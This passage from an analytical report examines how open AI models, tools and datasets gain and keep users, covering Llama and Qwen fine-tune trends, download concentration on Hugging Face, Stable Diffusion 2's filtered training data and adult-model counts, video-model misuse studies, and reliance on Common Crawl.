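where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which climbs from 0 to 1, and m is a constant that they set to 1. Each base model gets three numbers of its own. Immediacy, μ, governs how soon interest peaks, longevity, σ, how slowly it fades, and relative fitness, λ, how attractive the model is compared with others.

The reasoning is easier to see in the growth rate that this formula implies:

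new fine-tunes per month = λ · (c + m) · p(t)

Existing fine-tunes attract more, much as earlier adopters do in Arthur's model. But the growth rate is also proportional to p(t), which rises after release and then falls towards zero. Even the most popular model therefore stops gaining fine-tunes eventually, at a total of exp(λ) − 1, whereas the leader in Arthur's model keeps its advantage permanently. With λ = 7, μ = 1 and σ = 1, for example, a model has about 32 fine-tunes after 2.7 months, 680 after a year and 990 after two years, and levels off just below 1,100.

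The formula fits many models poorly, though. Bhandari and colleagues list results for the 50 base models with the most fine-tunes, and for ten of them the fitting procedure failed and returned the same placeholder values. These include Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two of the most important bases of the period. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the failures to irregular growth. All ten models also came out in July 2024 or later, so the procedure had only a few months of data.

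Some of the successful fits make no sense as predictions. For Llama 2 7B, λ is 17.2, which implies about 30 million fine-tunes eventually, or ten times the number of models of every kind on Hugging Face today. The team also applied the formula to downloads, and from 20 days of data they expected DeepSeek-R1 to reach 1.3 billion within 75 days of release. Lambert and Brand list it with 24.8 million in May 2026, sixteen months after its release. The two counts may use different methods, but that would not explain a fiftyfold gap. The idea that base models age still looks sound, since Mistral and Llama both did, but these parameters are too unreliable to predict when Qwen will be replaced.

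### Concentration fell, then rose

Longpre and colleagues use Hugging Face's internal logs to follow 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. They count one download per user per day and exclude models with fewer than 200 total downloads. One of their measures of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of competitors' shares. The index is 0.1 when ten developers have equal shares and 1 when one developer has the whole market.

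Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. Concentration then fell steeply, and the share of developers outside the top twenty rose from 20% to more than half. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, with DeepSeek and Qwen alone taking 14% of the downloads of recent models. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this is a cycle, in which a new technology spreads the market among more developers and the most successful of them then concentrate it again.

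These figures cover every type of model, so they are only indirect evidence about text. Much of the fall came from Stable Diffusion and the thousands of people who began to publish adapters for it. Many of the models that dominated before 2022 were classifiers or embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can search for similar texts, rather than generative models. In text generation, one leader replaced another while the overall market became less concentrated.

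### Why old models look more popular than they are

The most downloaded models seem older than this turnover would suggest. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news digest of the August report, dates thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models to 2022 and none to 2026. Some of the thirteen are probably older, because Hugging Face has no creation dates from before 2022.

Automatic downloading is part of the explanation. vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, downloads OPT-125M, a tiny Meta model from 2022, whenever its developers run certain tests. Each test adds to the download count, although nobody wants the model's output. This inflates the counts of small models most, because they need the least computing power to test with.

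The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire. Some of those downloads are surely automatic, but switching models also takes work. A company that has turned ten million documents into lists of numbers with one embedding model can't compare them with numbers from another, so it would have to process the whole collection again. If the old model is good enough for the search, the company has little reason to switch.

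To filter out automatic downloads, Longpre and colleagues count only downloads of models less than a year old. This removes most of the noise, but it also hides continued use of older models. Llama 3.1, for example, came out in July 2024, so it dropped out of their filtered figures in July 2025 no matter how many people were still using it. Filtered figures will therefore always show fairly quick turnover, while unfiltered figures will always make old models look important.

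Comments and proposed changes on a model's page continue for 43.49 days on average, according to *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025), which covers 1.12 million model pages up to December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had any such activity. Hugging Face repeats the claim, based on this average, that people lose interest in a model within about six weeks, but the average measures discussion and tells us little about how long people use a model. In the paper's closer look at users of Apple computers, many of the comments came from people who couldn't get a model to run. Someone who solves that problem has no reason to write again and may use the model for years.

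Estimates of China's share vary even more, because each count covers something different:

| Count | What it covers | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, one per user per day | 17.1% |
| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | Downloads over the past year, method not stated | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | All downloads of about 1,500 language models up to March 2026 | 56% |
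| Lambert and Brand | New derivatives of those models in February 2026 | 70% |

The lowest figure is low mainly because Longpre and colleagues put unaffiliated users (33.8%) and international online groups (23.8%) in separate categories. The largest of these groups, lmstudio-community, converts other developers' models for a desktop program and had 16.4% of downloads. When someone downloads its copy of a Qwen model, the download doesn't count as Chinese. Without these two categories, 42.4% of downloads remain, and China has about 40% of those. This is close to Hugging Face's 41%, so the two figures may rest on similar data, although Hugging Face doesn't explain its calculation. Repeat downloads could also contribute, since the public counts include them, according to AI World, which publishes statistics about the site.

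### Who stayed with Llama

Some signs of persistence remain despite these objections. From May 2025 to March 2026, Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about 10% of new derivatives even though, as Lambert and Brand note, the developers of both released few new models in that time. Automatic testing can't explain this, because someone has to make and upload each derivative. Llama 3.1 8B was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026, with 152 million downloads to 134 million for the nearest Qwen model, though the Llama model had been available two months longer.

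It is unclear whether these people are locked in by the test in the previous section. Qwen offers models of about the same size, and anyone who browses Hugging Face will have come across them, but it is harder to say whether they are better for a particular purpose. A researcher may need Llama 3.1 to compare new results with published ones, and a company may have rules against Chinese models. No published count separates long-standing Llama users from newcomers, so we also don't know whether people stay because of what they have already built. At most, then, a tenth of the people who make derivatives are locked in, and perhaps far fewer.

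A developer can also still succeed without an existing following for its open models. In 2025 OpenAI released two GPT-OSS models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. The larger GPT-OSS model had 19 times as many downloads after a week and 20 times as many after six months. MiniMax M2.1, from a Chinese company, started at four times as many but had fallen below the tenth model's number by the third month. No library of GPT-OSS adapters existed when the models came out, so their success must have come from their quality, OpenAI's name or demand for an American option.

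### What outlived LLaMA's lead

Some of the tools people built around LLaMA are still in use, although few of their users now run LLaMA itself. Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp in March 2023 to run LLaMA on an ordinary Mac, and the project introduced the GGUF file format that August. People now use both for Qwen, DeepSeek and nearly every other open-weight text model. The AI Wire reports that the number of GGUF repositories on Hugging Face grew by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 16% for the format of Hugging Face's own Transformers library. Alibaba's team had made only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. Repackagers made the rest, which is why llama.cpp users can try a new base model without changing anything else.

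LLaMA's internal design lasted as well. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 follow it closely, including how they encode the position of each word. Meta had assembled the design from earlier work, and GPT-J already used the same position encoding. Developers kept it because it worked and existing software could run it immediately. They have departed from it when they saw an advantage. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, activates only a small part of its network for each word and handles its memory of earlier text differently.

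Choksi and colleagues observed the same pattern among people who use MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips. Their comments cluster around one new release, taper off, and pick up again with the next. These users stick with their computers and tools but change models every few weeks.

Llama.cpp has strong network effects, since every converted model and every guide makes it more useful. Those effects alone don't amount to lock-in, and there is no good evidence that its users are passing up a better program. MLX took over part of the market on Macs, where it has an advantage, and the two now coexist. Users also have less reason to leave a program than a model, because developers can add support for a new design to llama.cpp through an update, but can rarely improve a finished model without replacing its weights. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this looks like a choice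 that has persisted without evident harm to its users.

### Is Qwen different?

Rai describes Qwen's growth as self-reinforcing, since more derivatives attract more users, who then make more derivatives. Its lead of 69% is larger than Mistral or Meta ever had, so the market may finally have tipped.

Adapters tie users to a model family less than they appear to. An adapter for Qwen 2.5 doesn't work on Qwen 3, which Alibaba trained afresh, so a user who wants the newest model has to remake it. Moving to a new Qwen saves little of that work compared with moving to a new Llama. Users do keep their knowledge of how the family behaves, the training settings that work for it, and the expectation that Alibaba will soon release another model. Alibaba has published more than 460 models in a wide range of sizes, most of them under permissive licences. Either habit or quality could account for the steady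 200 derivatives a day.

The Qwen family has already withstood one shock. Its technical lead, Lin Junyang, suddenly resigned in March 2026, according to Chinese press reports relayed by the programmer Willison. Five months later, Qwen3.8-27B set its record for likes. But Alibaba has not yet fallen behind its rivals as Meta did late in 2024, before Meta released a successor that failed to catch up. Nobody can therefore know yet how many of the people who build on Qwen would stay if its models were worse than its rivals'.

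## Image and video models: what happened when a safer version was released

Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. The new version suited many users less well than version 1, and most people who made their own image models kept building on version 1. Qwen's users have not had to make a similar choice so far. Hardly anyone built models of any kind on version 2, so the scarcity of adult models built on it is weak evidence that filtering works, though people often cite it as such.

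### From DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion

OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April 2022. It turned short descriptions into roughly photorealistic pictures, and people could use it only through OpenAI's website. OpenAI filtered sexual material out of the training data, blocked prompts that were explicit or named celebrities, checked the finished pictures, and suspended users who repeatedly broke the rules. Researchers later got around some of these measures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of particular people on a large scale.

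Stable Diffusion came out that August with open weights, less than five months after OpenAI's carefully guarded DALL-E 2. A research group at LMU Munich developed it with the companies Runway and Stability AI. Stability AI had planned to give the weights only to approved applicants, starting on 22 August, but someone leaked them a few days earlier. In September Hugging Face let anyone use the model on its site without signing up. Writing a few months later, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew called Stable Diffusion a copycat of DALL-E 2. They also blamed OpenAI for showing that such a system was possible and publishing much of its method.

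Neither version 1's licence nor its optional output filter could stop a determined user, and its makers had not removed the adult pictures from LAION-5B before training. The model was immediately popular. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* mentions hundreds of models built on version 1, and 33,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub in under two months. Civitai, a site for sharing such models, opened in November 2022. Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that the site had more than 231,000 models by January 2025, almost all of them adapters.

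### What Stability AI changed in version 2

Stable Diffusion 2.0 appeared in late November 2022, about five weeks after version 1.5. Stability AI had changed both the training data and the text encoder, which turns prompts into vectors.

Stability AI filtered the data with a LAION detector that estimates the probability that a picture is unsafe. The model card hosted by Microsoft Azure gives a threshold of 0.1 and describes it as conservative. At that threshold, the filter removes any picture rated more than 10% likely to be unsafe, including many harmless ones. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI admitted that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The new model was better at buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

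The text encoder in version 1 was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on its own private collection of captioned pictures. Version 2 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on different data. An encoder learns what an artist's name means from pictures of that artist's work captioned with the name. If the training data contains few of these, the encoder's vectors for the name contain little information about the style for the image network to use. Users had been adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy painter, to all sorts of prompts because it made the results look better, but this stopped working with version 2.

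The technology news site The Decoder reported that Stability AI had not singled out artists for removal from the training data, although many users assumed it had. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, called version 2 "a very different model" and noted that many old prompting tricks no longer worked, although it responded very well to lists of things to leave out. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* described the encoder as the most important change in the release.

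Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, judged the safer version's pictures noticeably better but called Stability AI's choices controversial. Users complained about the missing adult content, celebrities and artistic styles. Emad Mostaque, who ran the company, replied that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model trained on both adult content and pictures of children.

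The company partly gave way within about two weeks. When it announced version 2.1 on 7 December, it wrote, "We listened to our users". It had continued training version 2.0 on data from a less aggressive filter, which still removed adult content but wrongly removed fewer harmless pictures. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) describes the new threshold as much more lenient.

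### How many adult models people built

Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai that carry an adult tag. They found 37,075 for version 1, 186 for version 2 and 19,015 for Stable Diffusion XL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. They also give ratios of 0.49, 0.20 and 0.69. These are easy to mistake for shares, but each is the number of adult models divided by the number of other models. A ratio of 0.49 therefore means that about one model in three is adult (0.49 / 1.49 = 33%). Dividing the adult count by the ratio gives the number of other models:

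| | Version 1 | Version 2 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Adult models per other model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other models, calculated | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |
| Adult share, calculated | 33% | 17% | 41% |

The number of adult models fell by a factor of about 200 from version 1 to version 2, mostly because the total number of models fell by a factor of about 100, from roughly 113,000 to 1,100. The adult share only halved. Version 2 would have had only about 370 adult models even with version 1's adult share, but nearly 19,000 if it had kept its own lower share and had as many models in total as version 1.

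Searches for adult images on Civitai show a similar collapse. Kamachee and colleagues ran three searches for each version and got 128 results in total for version 2, at least 179,345 for version 1 and at least 300,000 for XL. The site shows no more than 100,000 results per search, so the true numbers for version 1 and XL are probably higher. The same picture can also appear in more than one search, so the totals may include duplicates.

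The study uses adult use as a stand-in for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because searching for NCII itself would raise legal and ethical problems. Adult use may change without a matching change in NCII. Many adult models generate cartoon or anime characters, for example, and an adult tag does not show whether a model depicts a real person.

### Why hardly anyone built on version 2

The number of models not made for adult content also fell, by a factor of about 80, even though someone who makes an adapter for watercolours or sports cars doesn't need a base model that can produce nudity. So the simplest explanation, that people who wanted adult content had no use for version 2, can't fully account for the decline.

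Incompatible adapters probably mattered little at first, because few people had many adapters in November 2022. Civitai had only just opened, and its users posted an average of 864 images a day in January 2023, compared with about 179,000 a day by the end of 2024. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a forum thread from the time of the release, one programmer joked about having just spent five hours fine-tuning version 1.5. Stable Diffusion XL also broke compatibility, when users had far more to lose, yet people built about 40 times as many models on it as on version 2.

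The text encoder fits the pattern better. Users left with version 2, which dropped OpenAI's original encoder, and came back with XL, which includes it as one of its two encoders. Picture quality also fits. Version 2.0 was worse at generating people, which many users cared about most, and XL was much better at nearly everything.

The filter may have had a larger effect than the halved adult share suggests. It removed many ordinary pictures of people, which made version 2 less useful even to people with no interest in adult content. The filter may also have worked through the network effect in Arthur's model. About a third of the models built on version 1 are adult. If their makers stayed with version 1 because of the filter, they could have given version 1 enough of a lead for others to follow, including those who would have preferred version 2.

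Version 2.1 used a looser filter, which should have brought many people back if the strict filter had been the only problem. But Kamachee and colleagues' count for version 2, which covers both releases, is still tiny. This suggests that the filter was not the sole cause, but it is not decisive. Version 2.1 was only version 2.0 with some more training, so it may not have recovered everything the first filter had removed, and users may already have settled on version 1.5 by then.

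The comparison shows that people made very few adult models from a filtered base, and that most of the drop came from a general lack of interest in that base. But it covers three releases from one company that changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the filter from those of the encoder and picture quality. Kamachee and colleagues say that design changes and community preferences may have contributed. The counts also don't show that version 2 reduced the total amount of adult material or NCII, because anyone who wanted to make it could keep using version 1.

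This is also not a clear case of lock-in, because version 2 was worse at what many users wanted. Many of them moved once a better option, XL, was available.

### What the base models produced by themselves

Tests of the base models, before anyone fine-tuned them, suggest that the filter in version 2 changed less than the Civitai counts imply. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the same provocative prompts. The probability of an inappropriate picture fell from 35% to 29% for sexual prompts, but rose from 39% to 40% across all prompts. One of the two classifiers that judged the pictures tends to flag harmless ones, so the true rates were probably lower.

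Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, made ten pictures for each of 1,334 prompts with Stable Diffusion versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL. Most of the prompts came from real users and were mainly sexual. The average share of unsafe pictures was 20.9% for version 1.5, 14.4% for 2.1 and 11.3% for XL.

The result for XL is hard to reconcile with Kamachee and colleagues' account. They infer that Stability AI went back to training on adult content after the backlash, because people began building adult models again. Wu and colleagues suspect that the company kept a similar filter, because the share of unsafe pictures kept falling. Stability AI has not disclosed what it did. Wu and colleagues' evidence is more informative about the base model, because the number of adult derivatives also depends on how good and how popular the base is. The claim that Stability AI reversed its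 policy is therefore weakly supported.

If unmodified XL produces the fewest unsafe pictures of the three, then the safest base model also had the highest proportion of adult derivatives. Testing a base model can't predict what people will make from it. Similarly, *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) found that models from Civitai, where users share their own fine-tunes, produced more harmful pictures than models from Hugging Face.

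### The bases that came later

Stability AI's next main release, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, came out in June 2024 and was received much like version 2. Users quickly posted generated pictures of people with mangled bodies. Many blamed filtering, though nobody outside the company could check. The licence also worried people who wanted to build on the model, and Civitai temporarily stopped hosting models made from it. Stability AI loosened the licence in July, but a strong competitor arrived weeks later.

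Black Forest Labs, whose founders include several of Stable Diffusion's original developers, released FLUX.1 in August 2024. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that around the start of 2025 its main version had about 1.1 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million. The paper also listed 15,349 image models from Hugging Face and Civitai that had Stable Diffusion or FLUX in the name and at least a modest number of downloads. FLUX accounted for 28% of them within about half a year of its release. The count misses models whose names don't mention the base model.

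People used both families for deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. These had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the roughly 2,000 models the researchers examined in detail, 96% depicted women. People made such models at a faster rate after FLUX came out, so those who misuse image models also switch when a better base model becomes available.

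Stable Diffusion 1.5 nevertheless remained in wide use. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found it to be the most common base for LoRA adapters on Civitai, although a count of everything on the site favours older bases, which have had longer to accumulate adapters. Newer work also depends on it. *Adapters as Data* (November 2026), a study of how adapters relate to one another, uses a fine-tune of version 1.5 that specialises in realistic portraits. There was good reason to use a four-year-old base, because comparing adapters makes sense only if they share a base, and others had already trained 64,974 adapters for that model, each to reproduce an artificial face. No such collection existed for adapters of a slightly larger size, so the researchers had to train a smaller set themselves.

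The count of 19,015 adult models for XL may leave out many models derived from it. Users fine-tuned XL so heavily, especially for anime and cartoon characters, that some of the resulting models became popular bases themselves, and Civitai lists some of these as separate categories.

Chinese developers have become more important here, as they have in text. Alibaba released Qwen-Image, with 20 billion parameters, in August 2025 and Z-Image, with 6 billion, that November. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2, with 32 billion, the same month as Z-Image. Z-Image needs about half as much memory as FLUX.1, which makes it a modern alternative for people who stayed with version 1.5 because of their hardware.

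### Unsafe pictures from newer models

In a test of 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026, newer models produced more unsafe pictures. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, gave every model the same prompts, most of them written to provoke unsafe results, and used a classifier to judge the pictures. The share judged unsafe rose by about 6 percentage points a year, or roughly 20 points over the period. The models included Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Z-Image.

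This is consistent with the falling rates that Wu and colleagues found, because their tests ended with XL in 2023 and consisted mainly of sexual prompts. Friedrich and colleagues covered nine categories of harm. The share of pictures with nudity stayed flat, while hate and self-harm rose most steeply. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that developers filter adult content from their training data and pay less attention to other kinds of harmful content.

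There are other possible explanations. A newer model follows instructions more closely and draws more realistically, so a classifier may recognise more of its pictures as unsafe even if its developer was just as careful. A developer that concentrates on preventing illegal material, such as CSAM, can also succeed and still do badly on a broad test. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes two of the model families in the comparison and supplied computing power for the study.

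Friedrich and colleagues tested the effect of training data by training the same small image model repeatedly and changing only the data. Their main collection had about 8 million pictures, mostly made by FLUX and Midjourney, and the classifier flagged 1.2% of them as unsafe. They removed the flagged pictures for one version and added extra copies of them for others. Then they gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them requests for unsafe images.

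| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Unsafe pictures produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Most of the effect comes from the first few per cent of unsafe pictures in the training data. Cutting their share from 1.2% to zero lowers the rate of unsafe output by 4 points, while cutting it from 9.6% to 5% lowers the rate by only about 1 point. A filter that leaves a small amount of unsafe material behind therefore loses much of the possible benefit. The proportion of unsafe pictures matters more than the number. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of 1 million instead of 8 million raised the unsafe rate from 20.6% to 26.2%. With harmless prompts, all the models produced about 1% unsafe pictures, so an ordinary user would notice no difference.

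The most important result for version 2 is that removing the unsafe pictures had no measurable effect on realism, match to the prompt, or predicted human preference. So filtering need not ruin a model, and version 2's trouble depicting people may have come from a crude filter. But the experiment removed 1.2% of the pictures, whereas Stability AI's filter removed far more than the adult ones. The quality tests also used captions of everyday scenes, so they might miss a loss that matters to a particular group of users, such as the loss of an artist's style.

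Even the fully filtered model produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of the prompts. A much stricter filter, which discarded every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, lowered the rate only to 13.6%. With real photographs from the web instead of generated pictures, the rate rose to 23.1%. A text encoder trained to avoid unsafe associations lowered it to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the image network can combine things it learned from harmless pictures into something harmful, and that no filter on single pictures can prevent this.

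Fine-tuning the models on about 3,000 attractive pictures, none of them unsafe, also reduced the benefit of filtering. The filtered model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, while the rate for the model trained on the most unsafe data rose from 26.4% to 32.2%. The filtered model was still safer, but by about 7 percentage points instead of 10. People who make derivatives routinely fine-tune on pictures like these.

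One of the study's tables of repeat runs appears to contain a copying error, because the first row and first column hold the same five numbers for both datasets it covers. The main result doesn't depend on this table, and a separate set of repeat runs came within 0.4 points of the original rates.

### Video: one family dominates

Open video models reached a similar stage about three years after image models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, reported finding 3,440 realistic AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

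Kamachee and colleagues wanted to know which models people use to make adult videos. They searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025, and grouped them into ten families. They looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most gave no usable counts, so they settled on six Reddit forums, three of them for adult content, together with Civitai and a site that archives its models.

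For each place they calculated a family's share of the adult results and its share of all other results. If a family has 10% of ordinary results and 20% of adult ones, the ratio is 2, which means that people use it disproportionately for adult content. (This differs from the ratio in their Stable Diffusion count, which divides one number of models by another.) The table gives each family's share of ordinary results first and of adult results second, in per cent:

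| Family | Forum posts | Models | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8 / 40.1 | 41.2 / 62.0 | 90.6 / 94.1 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0 / 45.5 | 8.8 / 7.8 | no count |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7 / 6.0 | 23.7 / 15.9 | 3.3 / 4.9 |
| LTX-Video | 10.9 / 0.5 | 2.5 / 5.9 | 6.1 / 1.0 |
| Mochi 1 | 4.4 / 0.2 | 13.6 / 0.7 | no count |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 7.7 / 2.3 | 5.6 / 4.0 | no count |
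| Cosmos | 6.0 / 0.1 | 3.7 / 3.0 | no count |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 10.1 / 4.7 | no count | no count |
| CogVideoX | 7.9 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.7 | under 0.1 |
| SeedVR2 | 4.7 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.1 | no count |

Alibaba's Wan leads by a wide margin and is the only model with a ratio above 1 in all three counts. Kamachee and colleagues also describe Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately used for adult content, but the evidence for these is thin. Each has a ratio above 1 in only one count, and for LTX-Video the forum and model counts give opposite results.

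Wan accounts for 94% of the adult videos on Civitai but also 91% of the others, so its share of adult videos mostly reflects its general popularity. Much the same was true of Stable Diffusion 1. The most widely used base model is usually also the most misused, so safeguards matter more in a popular base model than in an obscure one.

### What the video developers reported

Kamachee and colleagues then read the technical reports and licences of all ten families to see what developers had done about NCII. Five licences prohibit it. Alibaba's report on Wan has one sentence about filtering adult content from the training data, and Nvidia's report on Cosmos describes testing for sexual content and CSAM. None of the ten reports mentions training a finished model to suppress such content, or releasing a model in stages. They found no mention of safeguards against NCII for LTX-Video, SeedVR2 or Mochi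 1.

They wrote to all ten developers. Only the makers of CogVideoX replied, saying that they had filtered their data and tested the model, but they gave no details. The search may have missed some precautions because it covered only documents in English and several of the developers are Chinese. Developers may also have taken precautions without writing about them.

The safeguards that developers reported do not match how people used the models. Alibaba said it had filtered all of Wan's training data, yet Wan leads in adult content. Genmo reported no safeguards for Mochi 1, which accounts for 13.6% of ordinary models but only 0.7% of adult ones. Two sections of the Stable Video Diffusion licence prohibit NCII, yet the family has the largest share of posts in the adult forums. Perhaps Alibaba's filter was weak, or Mochi's training data happened to contain little adult material, but outsiders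 cannot tell without more information from the developers. The ten families therefore cannot show whether filtering works for video, and the Stable Diffusion releases remain the closest thing to a test.

### A closed model that failed

A closed model is only as safe as its developer wants it to be, so the contrast between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion does not show that closed models are safe in general. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, keeps the weights of its Grok Imagine model private but deliberately allowed it to make adult videos. Kamachee and colleagues included Grok in their forum count in November 2025 and found that it accounted for 12.7% of the adult discussions. Grok's ratio was 0.58, well below Wan's 1.39 on the same basis, so it did not look like a particular problem.

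That changed within weeks, when people began using Grok's image-editing feature in late December 2025 to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. At the peak, one researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. Users didn't need model weights, a graphics card or technical knowledge, and Grok was available on X, the social network where many of the pictures appeared.

X restricted some of these images after a public outcry, but Grok continued to make others. Because Grok runs on xAI's own servers, the company can change the model for every user at once. Stability AI could publish version 2 but could not make people switch to it.

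## Datasets: how they become common foundations and what happens when they are withdrawn

The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION had compiled from links to pictures on the web. LAION had started from someone else's archive of web pages and used an OpenAI model to decide which pictures to keep. Choices and mistakes that all these people made before Stable Diffusion existed therefore affected what it could draw.

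### Why researchers keep using the same datasets

A good dataset is expensive to make. Someone has to collect the examples and often pay people to label them, and only a few institutions have access to some kinds of data, such as medical records or recordings from self-driving cars. Anyone who reuses a published dataset avoids all of this.

Results are also easier to compare when everyone uses the same data. If two teams train and test on the same pictures, a difference in their scores probably comes from their methods. A new dataset has no earlier scores to compare with, so researchers may avoid it even if it is better. Each paper that uses a dataset adds results that later work can be compared with, which is a network effect like the one in Arthur's model. A good score on a dataset that reviewers recognise also helps a paper get published.

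Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how concentrated this reuse had become. They used Papers With Code, a catalogue kept by volunteers and researchers at Facebook, which linked 4,384 datasets to about 60,000 papers. They grouped the papers by task, such as face recognition or translation, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. If papers used dataset i a total of xᵢ times, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

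G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Koch and colleagues multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if a task has four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, the differences add up to 360, so G = 360/800 = 0.45 and the corrected value is 0.60. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, with a smaller rise, if any, in language research.

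The concentration did not come from a shortage of new datasets. These are the medians across tasks:

| Area | Papers using a dataset from another task | Datasets that researchers made for the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Researchers created many datasets for their own tasks but mostly used datasets designed for other tasks. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers tested their models on a dataset designed for image generation.

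Datasets introduced by twelve institutions, mostly Western universities and companies, accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses in this part of the study. Koch and colleagues accept some concentration, because a field needs shared tests to know whether it is making progress. They worry more about cases like face recognition, where most papers relied on eight datasets. Several of these had serious racial and gender biases, and their creators had already withdrawn two.

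More recent counts cover narrower fields. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) looked at 204 papers on educational data and found that 116 of the 172 datasets in them, or 67%, came from earlier publications. Winning a prize did not guarantee wide use. Two of the prize-winning datasets appeared in six papers each, but a third appeared in only one. *LAND* (2026), a survey of research on chips and sensors modelled on the nervous system, found that papers cited about 14 datasets for each new one released. Reuse is still common, but neither study shows whether the concentration that Koch and colleagues found has increased since 2020.

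### Common Crawl and the web text behind language models

Most of the datasets in that study were benchmarks, which researchers use to compare methods. Training a language model takes far more text than any benchmark contains, and many developers get most of it from Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit that has been copying web pages since 2008. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, left Google because he feared that the company's large collection of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation", and he wanted small companies and researchers to have a similar collection.

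*A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) draws on interviews with Common Crawl's director and its main engineer, and on what developers had written about using the archive. More than 80% of the tokens in GPT-3's dataset came from Common Crawl. OpenAI repeated the smaller sources more often during training, so Common Crawl made up about 60% of the text GPT-3 was trained on. Meta also took most of LLaMA's training text from Common Crawl.

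Common Crawl's raw archive is full of menus, error messages, duplicates, pornography and abuse, so developers filter it before training or, more often, use or recreate a version that someone else has filtered. The two best-known versions are C4, made by Google, and Pile-CC, which EleutherAI made as part of a larger dataset, The Pile.

The filters can have lasting effects that their makers didn't intend. For C4, Google removed every page containing a word from a public list of obscenities. This also removed harmless writing by and about gay and transgender people. For Pile-CC, EleutherAI trained a classifier to find pages resembling those that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. A language model trained on Pile-CC therefore partly reflects the taste of Reddit users up to April 2020.

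Researchers also use Common Crawl because they want results they can compare with earlier work. BigScience, a large research collaboration in 2021 and 2022, set out to build a more carefully chosen multilingual dataset. It still included a filtered part of Common Crawl, because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. BigScience had an alternative and the expertise to use it, so its decision is better evidence of a network effect than Common Crawl's popularity alone.

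Developers' dependence on Common Crawl does not seem to have weakened. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) still describes it as central to most AI training. Common Crawl estimates that it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. That estimate is probably too high for the biggest companies. Baack notes that Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have their own crawlers, and they publish too little about their recent training data for anyone to check the figure.

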